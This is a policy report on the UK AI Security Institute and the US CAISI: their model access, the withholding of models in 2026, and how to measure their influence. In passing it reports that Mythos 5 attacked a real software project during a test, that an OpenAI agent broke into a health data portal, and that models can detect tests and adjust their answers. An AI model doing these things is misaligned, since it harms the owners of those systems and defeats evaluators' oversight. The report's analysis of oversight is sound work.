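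Industry support gave CAISI some protection, but not much control over its own affairs. OpenAI published a blueprint on 2 June 2026 that proposed a stronger CAISI and a federal law overriding state rules on frontier AI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank. The company also talked to administration officials about preserving the centre's power. The halt on publication went ahead anyway. Developers may still have made CAISI harder to close, because an administration that wanted early access to models would have had to rebuild the centre's working relationships with them. But support from companies can also bring opposition from the companies' enemies, as Burns found.

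The companies' support may matter less if they turn to private testers. In September Trump asked leading developers for what he called "tremendous self-policing". Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, told the Associated Press that the government's evaluators have an unclear mission if companies set up internal testing or hire outside firms. CAISI's best response is probably to do work that private auditors can't, such as using secret government information to compare unreleased models from several companies. The NSA could offer the same for hacking, so CAISI has more room in biology and chemistry.

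Steady funding seems to have mattered a good deal, though its effect is hard to separate from that of political goodwill. Yearly appropriations kept CAISI running, but it remained small enough that a few White House decisions could change most of what it did. AISI's larger budget paid for a technical staff that another department could not quickly match. A minister who wanted a different AI policy still had good reason to keep those people, and moving the institute to the Cabinet Office was easier than building a new one there.

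## Working with other governments and depending on them

AISI's fairly secure position at home did not protect it from decisions in Washington. In September 2026, it became public that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers. The White House reportedly dropped the request less than three weeks later, but the episode showed how much AISI's access depends on the US government's tolerance. AISI also gets things from foreign partners that it could not easily produce alone.

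### What partners abroad can offer

Two institutes that test the same model can divide the work and check each other's results. If they run the same tasks and get very different scores, one of them has probably set up the test badly, and they can find the mistake before reporting to ministers. An institute with little access of its own may gain the most, because a partner can tell it about models that developers haven't shown it.

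Staff exchanges pass on skills that reports leave out, such as how to tell whether a model failed a task or the testing software malfunctioned. Shared methods also help institutes report results in the same way, so an Australian official can use a British finding more confidently.

Foreign partners and access to foreign models also improve an institute's standing with its own government. On 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. According to Hansard, the minister offered this as evidence that the UK was "not a bystander" on AI security. An institute that gives ministers such evidence is easier to defend in budget meetings, but it may come under pressure when the access stops.

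Cooperation has limits, because each government also wants to influence the rules. The Centre for Future Generations found in 2024 that countries were setting up institutes partly to promote their own vision of international AI governance. It thought this competition had been useful so far because it encouraged more countries to set up institutes. But it also saw a continuing tension between national interests and cooperation.

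### The UK and US partnership

The British and American institutes signed their partnership in April 2024. According to AISI's summary, they agreed to test advanced models jointly, share research and model access, and let experts move between them. The joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 followed within nine months.

The partnership survived the change of president and the renaming of both institutes. In July 2026, AISI published a preliminary assessment, made jointly with CAISI, of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The institutes found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models. White House officials had already told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, although they allowed a report on another Chinese model that same month. A foreign partner can give an institute another place to publish, but probably only if the institute's own government doesn't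 object.

The two institutes' joint publications have therefore moved from unreleased American models to a Chinese competitor's model. The institutes may still test American models together in private, but a joint assessment of a Chinese model fits CAISI's new purpose better and is much less likely to embarrass an American company.

Evidence of staff transfers is harder to find. AISI's public list of its work, which runs from early 2024 to late October 2026, mentions none. CAISI employs only US citizens, which would at least complicate a long posting there for British staff.

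| AISI's partner | Date | What they agreed | Joint tests or papers in AISI's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inria, a French research institute | February 2024 | To advance AI safety research together | None |
| US institute, now CAISI | April 2024 | Joint tests, shared research and model access, staff transfers | Tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Kimi K3 |
| Australian institute | May 2026 | Work on evaluation practice, shared research findings | None yet |
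| German government | June 2026 | To cooperate on developing AI safely and understanding its risks | None yet |

The list would not show findings that partners exchanged privately, so it probably understates what the agreements have produced.

### Australia and Germany

Narayan and Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, signed the Australian memorandum in Canberra in May 2026, according to GovTech Review's *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security* (2026). The two institutes will follow developments in frontier AI, including its use in attacking and defending computer networks. They will also study emerging risks and develop good practice for testing, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *UK and Australia pact on AI security risks* (2026).

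The agreement gives Australia a second source of information about new models, beyond its own memorandum with Anthropic, which provides only for technical exchanges. Australia therefore depends partly on AISI, which depends on American developers and the White House. If AISI loses access to a model, it will have less information to share with Australia.

The UK may eventually gain more from Australia than it expected in May, because Australia has since announced plans to require frontier developers to accept independent evaluation. If Australia passes such a law, AISI will have a close partner with a legal right to information, though the law might restrict what Australia could share.

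The statement with Germany, which AISI published on 30 June, is vaguer. Neither agreement had led to a published joint test by late October, but the older one was only five months old. The British and American institutes took more than seven months to publish their first joint result, even though both had staff and were negotiating with the same developers.

### The international network

The network of institutes grew out of an agreement at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Its members promised to promote the "safe, secure and trustworthy" development of AI, but each could decide what that meant for its own institute. Several members, including Germany and Italy, had not yet announced detailed plans for an institute, according to the Centre for Future Generations.

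In July 2025 AISI reported on joint tests of AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security. Agents suit joint work because teams running similar tests can see how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the set-up.

The network met again before India's AI summit in February 2026 and published a summary of what its members agreed on about evaluation and what they had yet to settle. At its Seoul meeting that July, it produced the best-practice guidance that a standards committee could now use as a starting point.

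By February 2026 the network had replaced "safety" and "institutes" in its name with "measurement", "evaluation" and "science". The change probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay involved, and it suits the EU's AI Office, which is not strictly an institute. The British government still values the network. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026) names it as one of the main ways AISI shares good practice abroad.

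The members had hoped for more. At the Seoul summit, countries and companies agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's abilities would pose severe risks, and planned to confirm them in Paris in February 2025. The network's later publications on AISI's list cover methods for testing and reporting, which are easier to agree on. A shared threshold would imply that some models should not be released, and a government that opposes global rules on AI has little reason to agree to one.

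### A warning in June 2026

The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic on 12 June 2026, ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026).

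The minister told the Lords about AISI's early access to Mythos and Fable four days after a US order had cut off foreign users. The order also shows a weakness of staff exchanges, because a British tester working in California would have counted as a foreign national and could have lost access too.

Oxford researchers warned Parliament that the UK could not rely on access to the most advanced models (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*). Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin School's AI governance programme, called AI "a core national capability".

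AISI seemed to be in a better position than other foreign users. After the controls ended, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a limited group of approved American organisations, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026), but AISI was running the model in its own tests by 25 July. Losing access to the next version therefore changed AISI's position.

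### September 2026: British testers have to wait

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access. The model had relaxed safeguards, and only approved partners could use it. This was the first time Anthropic had excluded AISI from pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites a Financial Times report that similar American organisations did get access. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

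Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations". According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the company added that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. Anthropic did not explain why AISI was not among the first to get access.

In the same week, however, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro when asked about Mythos 5.1.

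AISI was also having trouble with Parliament. On 7 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that a request for a meeting in July had gone unconfirmed until that week. AISI had then proposed a date when members would be away. In the letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), Byrne asked for a reply by 15 September. The letter concerned an inquiry into AI and work and did not mention Anthropic. But AISI may soon need legislators to defend its access, so it should not keep them waiting for nearly two months.

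In a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, quoted by The Tribune, De Zoete wrote that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI spoke daily with its industry partners, including Anthropic. Mint reports that he also cited the test of GPT-6 Astra and AISI's "trusted relationships" with developers.

His letter was reassuring on one point, since Anthropic had evidently not singled out AISI. But AISI was valuable to the British government partly because it could get models that other foreign organisations couldn't. If it now had to wait with everyone else outside the US, it had lost that advantage, at least for Mythos 5.1.

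On 17 September King Charles received the heads of several AI companies at Dumfries House in Scotland, according to Scripps News' *The king and AI* (2026). On 22 September Burnham met Trump at the United Nations in New York, on the day of his speech to the General Assembly.

Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, then led by Sean Cairncross, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. The official said this was "because they're American companies" and that the policy had applied to every new frontier model.

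A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. In public, the British government played the story down, saying AISI still worked closely with the US government and both companies, according to the Bloomberg report in Business Standard.

According to CNA, Australia had revealed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June. The timing was awkward for Washington too, because the incident gave the White House a reason to want models checked before they spread but also showed why a foreign government might want to test them itself.

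### What the request probably changed

The official's claim that this had always been the policy is hard to check. Earlier in the year, AISI had received Mythos and Fable before their release, but American testers may have had them first. Bloomberg described the request as a change of policy.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had also submitted to the US government's voluntary review, may show how such a rule could work. If the American review ended early enough, OpenAI could comply with the White House's wishes and still give AISI the model before launch. Under such a rule, British access would depend on how quickly the Americans finished and how long the company was willing to delay the launch.

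AISI could have formal permission to test a model but little or no time to do it. Suppose a developer sets aside 30 days for government testing, and AISI has to wait for an American review to finish before it can start. If the review takes 20 days, AISI has 10 left. If it takes all 30, AISI has none unless the developer delays the launch.

The White House's request probably explains why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, but the evidence is indirect. Politico reported only that Anthropic "appears" to have complied, the company declined to comment, and nobody has disclosed when the White House first asked. Anthropic may have had its own reasons to limit a model with relaxed safeguards to a few American organisations.

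The number of models AISI missed is also uncertain. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treats these as a second loss for AISI, but neither company confirmed withholding them from AISI. According to The Indian Express, ministers never acknowledged a wider loss of access. Outsiders could not check the number because the government had told Parliament in January that it "does not give a running commentary" on the models being tested (Hansard).

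The White House seems to have relied on a request rather than an order. Anthropic had good reason to take it seriously because the Commerce Department had shown in June that it could take two of the company's models off the market within hours. The US government's past use of enforcement power made its informal requests more effective. The British government could offer Anthropic expert testing and goodwill, but it could not make a comparable threat.

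The terms of the 2024 partnership included sharing access to models, but the partnership didn't prevent the request, because CAISI had no authority over a White House office. An agreement between two institutes can't bind the officials above them, even when it organises the institutes' own work.

### October 2026: the reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request. Developers could again give AISI early access without upsetting the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The Telegraph's report came 40 days after Mythos 5.1 launched and 17 days after Politico's story.

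In a speech at Imperial College London the next day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan confirmed that the government had been working to keep AISI's access. He said that AISI was now testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. This is limited evidence that AISI kept its access, because Google makes Gemini and the White House had reportedly made its request to OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not name all the models or say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

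Later events show more clearly that the working relationship between AISI and Anthropic survived the dispute. On 23 October they published analyses of the July incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test. Anthropic replayed the test from a point shortly before the attack, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. However, the analyses concerned a model that AISI already had.

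On 1 December AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network that took five months to design and build. GPT-6.2 Astra finished in just over five hours without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI ran the test without the usual safeguards, so it still had deeper access to OpenAI's newest models than an ordinary customer gets. That access doesn't establish that AISI received GPT-6.2 Astra before the public did.

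### Why access came back

Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the reversal. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the order of events and from British ministers, who had an interest in taking credit.

The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying for the UK's renewed access to new models, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan credited conversations with the US government and the developers, from the gathering at Dumfries House to the talks at the United Nations. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, also reports that he thought the King's event had helped restore access.

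These accounts are plausible, but neither meeting settled the matter at once. The King's guests met a week before Politico's story and Burnham saw Trump two days before it, yet a British official was still confirming the request on 25 September. The meetings may have started a negotiation that succeeded in October, or officials may have done most of the work afterwards.

Another possibility is that the Americans had finished testing the models they were worried about. The official said the aim was to go first, which implies that AISI would get access later. This would explain why AISI got particular models, but it fits less well with the Telegraph's account that the administration had reversed the request itself.

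American policy was also changing for other reasons. On 4 October, a week before the reversal, Trump had announced his Super Intelligence Force, and this may have weakened the cyber director's control over such questions. On 9 October the administration's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Reuters saw the reversal as a sign of a softer attitude to international work on AI safety. Trump still opposed global regulation, but he could let an ally test American models without accepting any.

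Washington also had practical reasons to keep AISI involved. AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI, it had helped CAISI assess a Chinese model that summer, and its tests in July had found dangerous behaviour in an American model. British negotiators had good reason to raise these points, but there is no public evidence that the points persuaded the White House.

British lobbying probably helped, because ministers raised the issue at the highest level and the White House could agree without giving up much. It is much harder to tell whether the lobbying would have worked without the wider change in American policy. UK law played no direct part, since Britain had no legal power to demand the models in September or October. This doesn't show whether such a power would have brought them sooner.

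Neither government has published the terms of the restored access, so outsiders don't know whether American testers still go first, how long AISI has to wait or whether the arrangement covers models with relaxed safeguards. The White House could make the same request for the next model.

### Making access harder to cut off

The British government could ask Washington for a written understanding about when AISI tests new models. The best version would let AISI test alongside the American agencies. If the White House insisted on going first, the two governments could set a maximum wait for AISI and a minimum number of days for it to test before launch. AISI could also offer to report serious weaknesses to American agencies immediately, which would partly answer the official's concern about securing American systems first. A written understanding would not bind a president who changed his mind,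 but officials would find it harder to end quietly.

Working with several developers helps only a little if one government can influence them all. Google was not part of the reported request, and AISI was able to test its newest model. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American, so the White House could probably make the same request of it.

The government also wants Britain to develop more of its own technology. In June it told the Lords that it was investing £500 million in British AI companies and £1.1 billion in a hardware plan. This may give the UK more bargaining power over time, but it won't soon give AISI a British substitute for American companies' upcoming models.

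If a developer withholds its models, AISI can still study similar hacking abilities a few months later in open-weight models. That would be soon enough for much of its research, but too late to warn a bank or a hospital before the developer released its more powerful model.

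## Judging whether an institute has influence

A parliamentary committee or state auditor judging an institute's influence should look separately at its activity, its access, how developers respond to its findings, and which decisions those findings changed. Activity is the easiest to count, but only changed responses and decisions amount to influence. AISI, for example, regained early access to American models in October 2026, but early access does not by itself change what developers or governments do.

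### Four things to measure

An institute's activity is the number of models it tests and reports it issues. A very low count is informative, because an institute that tests almost nothing can't influence much, but a high count is less informative. CAISI's 40 evaluations and AISI's 30 models are totals that count a month of work the same as an afternoon's. Some tests may also reveal less than they seem to. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) cites research in which frontier models could tell a test from ordinary use with up to 80% accuracy, and warns that they can adjust their answers when they detect a test.

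Access has three parts: the share of major releases that the institute tests before launch, the number of days it has to test them, and how deeply it can examine them. The share depends heavily on what counts as major. If an institute tests nine major models before launch in a year, its share is 75% if 12 releases count as major, but 30% if 30 do. The assessor should therefore fix the definition in advance, for example as any model that beats its developer's previous best on a public index. For the number of days, the median is more useful than the best case, because an institute will want to cite its best case.

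Response means the share of serious findings that developers act on, and how long they take. The calculation has to include faults that are still open, because the median time for completed repairs alone can be very misleading. If a developer repairs five faults in two days each and leaves five others open for a year, that median is two days.

Changed decisions include delayed launches, expensive redesigns, regulators' instructions and new rules. They will be few, so the assessor should examine each one rather than count them. As in the earlier test for policy, the assessor should ask whether the person deciding would probably have acted differently if the institute's results had come out the other way.

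### Why it is hard to assign credit

Suppose an institute reports 20 serious faults and the developer repairs 15, nine of which its engineers had already recorded. A press release could truthfully announce that the developer acted on 75% of the findings, but only six of the repairs concern faults the developer had not found itself.

Six is a reasonable first estimate of the institute's influence, but the true number could be lower, because the engineers might have found some of the six themselves a week later. It could also be higher, because they might have left some of the nine alone until the institute showed that an attacker could use them. In a similar case, CAISI's working attack on ChatGPT Agent made two apparently harmless flaws urgent.

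Outsiders usually can't do even this much, because the reports and the engineers' records are confidential. The institute and the developer can see them, but both gain from public credit, and neither has much reason to publicise a finding that had no effect. Araujo and colleagues noted in 2024 that some critics already worried about the institutes' impartiality because of their closeness to industry. These concerns are a good reason to have someone else do the assessment.

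Counting the fixes developers make after an institute's tests can also understate its influence. A developer that expects a hard test may spend an extra month improving its safeguards beforehand. The testers then find fewer problems, so the institute has fewer fixes to cite, even if it had more effect that year than in any other.

### Evidence that helps

Dated records are the most useful evidence. Before testing starts, the developer could give an independent auditor a sealed, dated list of the faults it knows about and which ones it plans to fix. The auditor could later compare the list with the institute's findings and publish only the totals. This would cost little and reveal nothing useful to an attacker. The comparison would show whether the institute told the developer anything new, but not what the developer would have found later by itself.

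Developers' system cards are useful evidence of an institute's influence when they record who found a fault and what the company changed. An assessor should give more weight to a card in which the company admits an unrepaired fault than to one in which it thanks the institute for a useful collaboration, because the admission is against the company's interest.

The record should also list refusals of access, because an institute's published work otherwise shows only the models it obtained. Rost points out that when a developer declines to share a model with AISI before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. The press revealed why models were withheld in September 2026, the most important known gap in access.

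Comparisons can partly show what would have happened without the institute. An assessor could check whether a developer repairs faults faster when the institute reports them than when private researchers do, or whether safeguards improve more in the areas the institute attacks. Comparing companies that cooperate with companies that don't is more likely to mislead, because the cooperative ones were probably more careful to begin with. An institute that only has time to attack half of a developer's safeguards could choose which half at random. Comparing the two halves would be much fairer, though with so few major releases a year it might take several years to show anything.

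Rost rates AISI's design instead of its results. On a four-point scale, AISI's accountability is "adequate" and its legitimacy "strained", but its power to correct AI systems is "failing". Rost acknowledges that these are one person's judgements. The last rating also mostly restates AISI's lack of enforcement power, so any body that can only advise would score badly on it, even if people usually took its advice.

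### Scoring companies on their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that signed eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company pays outsiders who report flaws. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

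The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The study gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower one fits the company scores it reports.

The indicator closest to an institute's work is sharing information with government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met it, because of their 2024 memoranda with the American institute. A company scores the point by signing an agreement that permits testing, even if little or no testing follows. The indicator also misses some real access, since Google scored zero although Google DeepMind had reportedly been giving AISI its models before release since at least spring 2024.

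Some of the high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them met the commitment automatically because they made no models that generate either. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which any company selling a product would do.

The study also can't show that the commitments changed anything, because it has no scores from before the companies signed. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership may have improved the members' behaviour, or more careful companies may have been more likely to join. Wang and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend that companies report what they did differently because of a commitment.

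*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines how much companies promise. It scores the safety policies that 12 companies published after the 2024 Seoul summit against 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

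The same companies had scored 43% and 80% in the White House study. The two sets of scores don't conflict, because the White House study measured whether there was public evidence that a company had met a fairly loose commitment, while the other measured how closely its written policy matched mature risk management. Neither study measured what happens inside the companies.

The second study matters more for judging an institute. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and that many policies say only that the company "may consider" steps such as pausing development. If a policy sets no measurable limit, a developer can receive an alarming test result and release the model anyway without breaking the policy. An assessor then can't use the policy to tell whether the institute's finding made a difference. Some companies had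 also weakened their policies without explaining why, so an assessor should keep dated copies.

### An older body that can only recommend

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated accidents since 1967. It makes recommendations to regulators, manufacturers and operators, but it can't order them to act. According to the NTSB's *FY2025 Performance and Accountability Report*, it has issued more than 15,600 recommendations and closed 82% of them as "acceptable". An AI institute with a similar record would have influence.

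The figure depends on how the board classifies recommendations. The NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines a recommendation as acceptable if the recipient did what the board asked, did more, or met the same goal in another way. The board itself decides which status applies. It can also close a recommendation as unacceptable, reconsidered, overtaken by events or replaced by a newer one.

The performance report doesn't specify whether the 82% includes recommendations that are still open, of which there were 1,143 in September 2025. If it leaves them out, the board has closed as acceptable about 76% of all the recommendations it has issued. The rate also appears to be cumulative since 1967, so it would hardly change at first if recipients began ignoring the board. In the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009), it stays between 80.5% and 82.5% for two decades.

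A smaller sample gives a better idea of recent performance. Roggow (2025), in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*, followed the 187 aviation recommendations that the board issued from 2015 to 2019. By January 2025, the board had closed 80 as acceptable and 29 as unacceptable, and 69 were still open. It closed the other nine because it had reconsidered them or the recipient no longer existed.

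| Way of counting the same 187 recommendations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Acceptable closures as a share of all recommendations | 43% |
| Acceptable closures as a share of all closures | 68% |
| Acceptable closures as a share of acceptable and unacceptable closures | 73% |
| Acceptable closures plus open cases with an acceptable plan, as a share of all | 72% |

An institute could report any of these as the share of findings that developers acted on. I would use the first, because it doesn't count plans, and publish the number of open cases beside it.

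The median closed recommendation took 1,463 days, or about four years, to close, and the open ones will raise that figure. But a recommendation can be carried out well before it is closed. When the board urgently asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to ban open-door flights with harnesses that passengers couldn't quickly release, the FAA did so in three days, and the board closed the recommendation after 129 days. An AI institute should record both the date a recommendation is carried out and the date it is closed.

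The board also partly addresses the problem of credit. If a recipient had already done what a recommendation asks before the board issued it, the board normally closes the case as reconsidered, not as a success. This standard is stricter than the one most institutes apply in their publicity, and may be too strict, because recipients often act on what investigators tell them during an investigation. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* counts such steps separately as "safety actions" and lists 356 for that year. For example, after a light rail vehicle hit a barrier in Pennsylvania, the operator worked with investigators and cut approach speeds at the ends of its lines from 15 to 5 miles an hour.

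### Why the NTSB has an easier job

The NTSB has legal advantages that AISI and CAISI lack. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, its investigators can do anything necessary to conduct an investigation, so they don't need a manufacturer's permission to examine the wreckage. The transportation secretary must answer each NTSB recommendation within 90 days, with a timetable for adopting it or reasons for refusing, and the board publishes the answer.

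The board also investigates accidents that have already happened and publishes its reports. A family that lost someone in a crash can read what caused it and ask why nobody has fixed the problem. AISI tries to find dangers before they hurt anyone, and usually reports them privately.

Perhaps most importantly, the board can address its advice to a regulator with the power to impose it on a whole industry. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The board urgently recommended closing part of a helicopter route, and the FAA closed it, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. A working group had earlier asked the FAA to move or remove the route, without success. The FAA may have acted this time because of the board's standing, the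 67 deaths, or both.

Even these advantages are sometimes not enough. Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025), investigative journalists at the University of Maryland, found that the federal rail regulator had fully implemented only five of the 81 recommendations it received from the board between 2015 and 2024. This figure slightly overstates the failure, because the regulator had had little time to act on the newest recommendations, and it told the journalists that it was acting or planning to act on more than 70% of those still open. But some delays have been very long. The board first recommended studying automatic train control in 1970. In 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, Congress required railways to install it, and they finished in 2020. Murphy and colleagues attribute much of the delay to industry lobbying.

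An AI institute therefore shouldn't treat 82% as a target. Because patching a filter takes days while changing a federal rule takes years, an institute might well beat that figure and still have less influence than the NTSB. A fairer comparison would separate cheap repairs from costly ones. For costly repairs, the rail regulator's record is a warning about what happens when an industry has both a reason to resist and friends in government.

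### AISI and CAISI on these measures

The table applies the method to the two institutes as of early December 2026.

| Measure | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Activity: tests | 30 models in its first two years | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Activity: publication | Regular, including results on named models | Mostly halted since June 2026, except for guidance and one report on a Chinese model |
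| Access: share of major releases seen before launch | Unknown; at least one miss in September 2026 | Unknown |
| Access: days before launch | Less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5; otherwise unknown | Unknown |
| Access: depth | Reduced safeguards and internal documents in work with OpenAI and Anthropic | Models with reduced or no safeguards "frequently" |
| Response: findings acted on | Some of more than a dozen reports to OpenAI in 2025; total unknown | Both new flaws in ChatGPT Agent; total unknown |
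| Response: time to repair | Unknown | One business day for those two flaws; otherwise unknown |
| Decisions: launches delayed | None known | None known |
| Decisions: government action | Ministers' warning and Ofcom's letter to operators after the Mythos tests | Unknown |

CAISI has the best-documented repair, because OpenAI described the flaws as new and disclosed how fast it fixed them. But two flaws in one product in 2025 are weak evidence about a centre that has run dozens of evaluations. AISI has a stronger case for influence on government, mainly because of Ofcom's letter. CAISI's national security partners may have acted on its findings in secret, so the "unknown" in its cell for influence on government should not count as a zero.

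Most of the known entries are disclosed successes, so the full totals could be much worse, or better if most of the work led to repairs that nobody announced. It is reasonable to conclude from the present record that both institutes have caused some repairs and that AISI has changed at least the timing and content of some official warnings, but how often either happens is unknown.

Parliament and Congress could get most of the missing numbers by asking for them. Each institute should be able to report yearly totals of reported and repaired faults, how many major models it requested and received, and the median number of days it had with each. The NTSB's status categories would need little change to cover the faults. In 2025 the NTSB's recommendations staff followed up by reviewing 132 responses and holding 62 meetings with recipients, a workload that a few people at AISI could probably handle.

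## Whether voluntary access helps or hinders regulation

AISI's tests have led to repairs and official warnings, but three years after the institute was founded, the UK still has no law requiring developers to submit models for testing. Supporters of voluntary access think it builds regulatory capacity, meaning the knowledge, staff, information and legal authority a state needs to make and apply rules. Critics think it gives ministers an excuse not to make rules and draws the institute too close to the companies.

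### How access can prepare a government to regulate

The UK government founded AISI to understand the risks of advanced AI and "enable its governance", according to the institute's founding paper. In 2023 few officials anywhere knew enough to write a workable rule on dangerous models, which would have had to specify which abilities were dangerous and how to measure them. An official who has spent a year testing models knows how long a test takes, which documents to ask for and how a company could obey the wording of a rule without making its model safer.

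The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* finds that British regulators often lack technical AI expertise, as well as resources and powers. Computer Weekly quotes Narayan, the AI minister, describing AISI as "building scientific capability inside government".

Voluntary testing also gives lawmakers a practice they can write into law. The Labour government promised an AI bill in 2024, and *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that one of the bill's main aims was to make companies keep their existing promises to submit models for testing. Parliament would have been making a practice already in use compulsory, which is much easier than designing a new requirement.

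Voluntary access can also show where a law is needed, particularly when that access fails. In November 2026, two months after AISI missed Mythos 5.1, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among the ten gaps it identified. A government without a testing programme might not have noticed this gap.

But a regulator needs more than knowledge and staff. Rost uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an overseer must be able to see what someone does, make them justify it and impose consequences. Voluntary access lets AISI see a good deal and ask some hard questions, but it doesn't let AISI impose consequences. The knowledge also loses value over time. If a law takes ten years to pass, many of the people who learned from the early tests will have left, and the tests themselves will be useless.

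### How access can take the place of rules

Ministers have less need to legislate when they can point to a working voluntary testing arrangement. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Narayan, in evidence to Parliament on 8 July 2026, said legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, but noted that AISI already received recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. If developers cooperate partly to make legislation less likely, they would want ministers to respond this way.

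It is harder to show that access caused the delay. According to Jackson, anonymous Labour sources told The Guardian in early 2025 that ministers were holding the bill back to please the Trump administration. That would be enough to explain the delay with or without AISI. South Korea set up an institute and passed an AI law within about a month of each other, so a government can do both.

Dependence on developers may also make an institute timid. Suppose four companies supply all the unreleased models that AISI tests, in equal numbers. If one of them leaves, AISI loses a quarter of its models, while the company loses one of several outside testers. Before publishing a harsh report, AISI's director has to consider whether it is worth risking access to the company's next model. Even without a threat from the company, staff may soften a sentence or wait for the company to fix a problem before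 publishing, and each decision may be defensible by itself.

In the second half of 2026, AISI published embarrassing findings about models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. But outsiders cannot know how many reports it decided not to write. A legal right to test models would reduce the pressure on AISI to hold back criticism, because an offended company could no longer respond by withholding its next model.

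### How capture could work in a body that makes no rules

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth a fortune to a few companies and cost each member of the public very little, so the companies organise to get it and the public hardly notices. An AI safety institute cannot offer such rules, but it can give developers a reassuring report or advise ministers that a law can wait.

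A House of Lords committee warned in 2024 of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture as a few technology firms raced to dominate the market, according to the Society for Computers & Law. An institute faces this risk partly because a developer knows far more about its model than the testers do and chooses which version and which documents they see. Anthropic's list of known weaknesses helped AISI and CAISI attack its filters, but such a list can also steer testers towards problems the company has already thought of.

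In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which testers examine one version of a model and customers get another. Even small changes to a product can override its safety features. Even if the developer doesn't intend to deceive anyone, the government's test can lend credibility to a version that was never tested.

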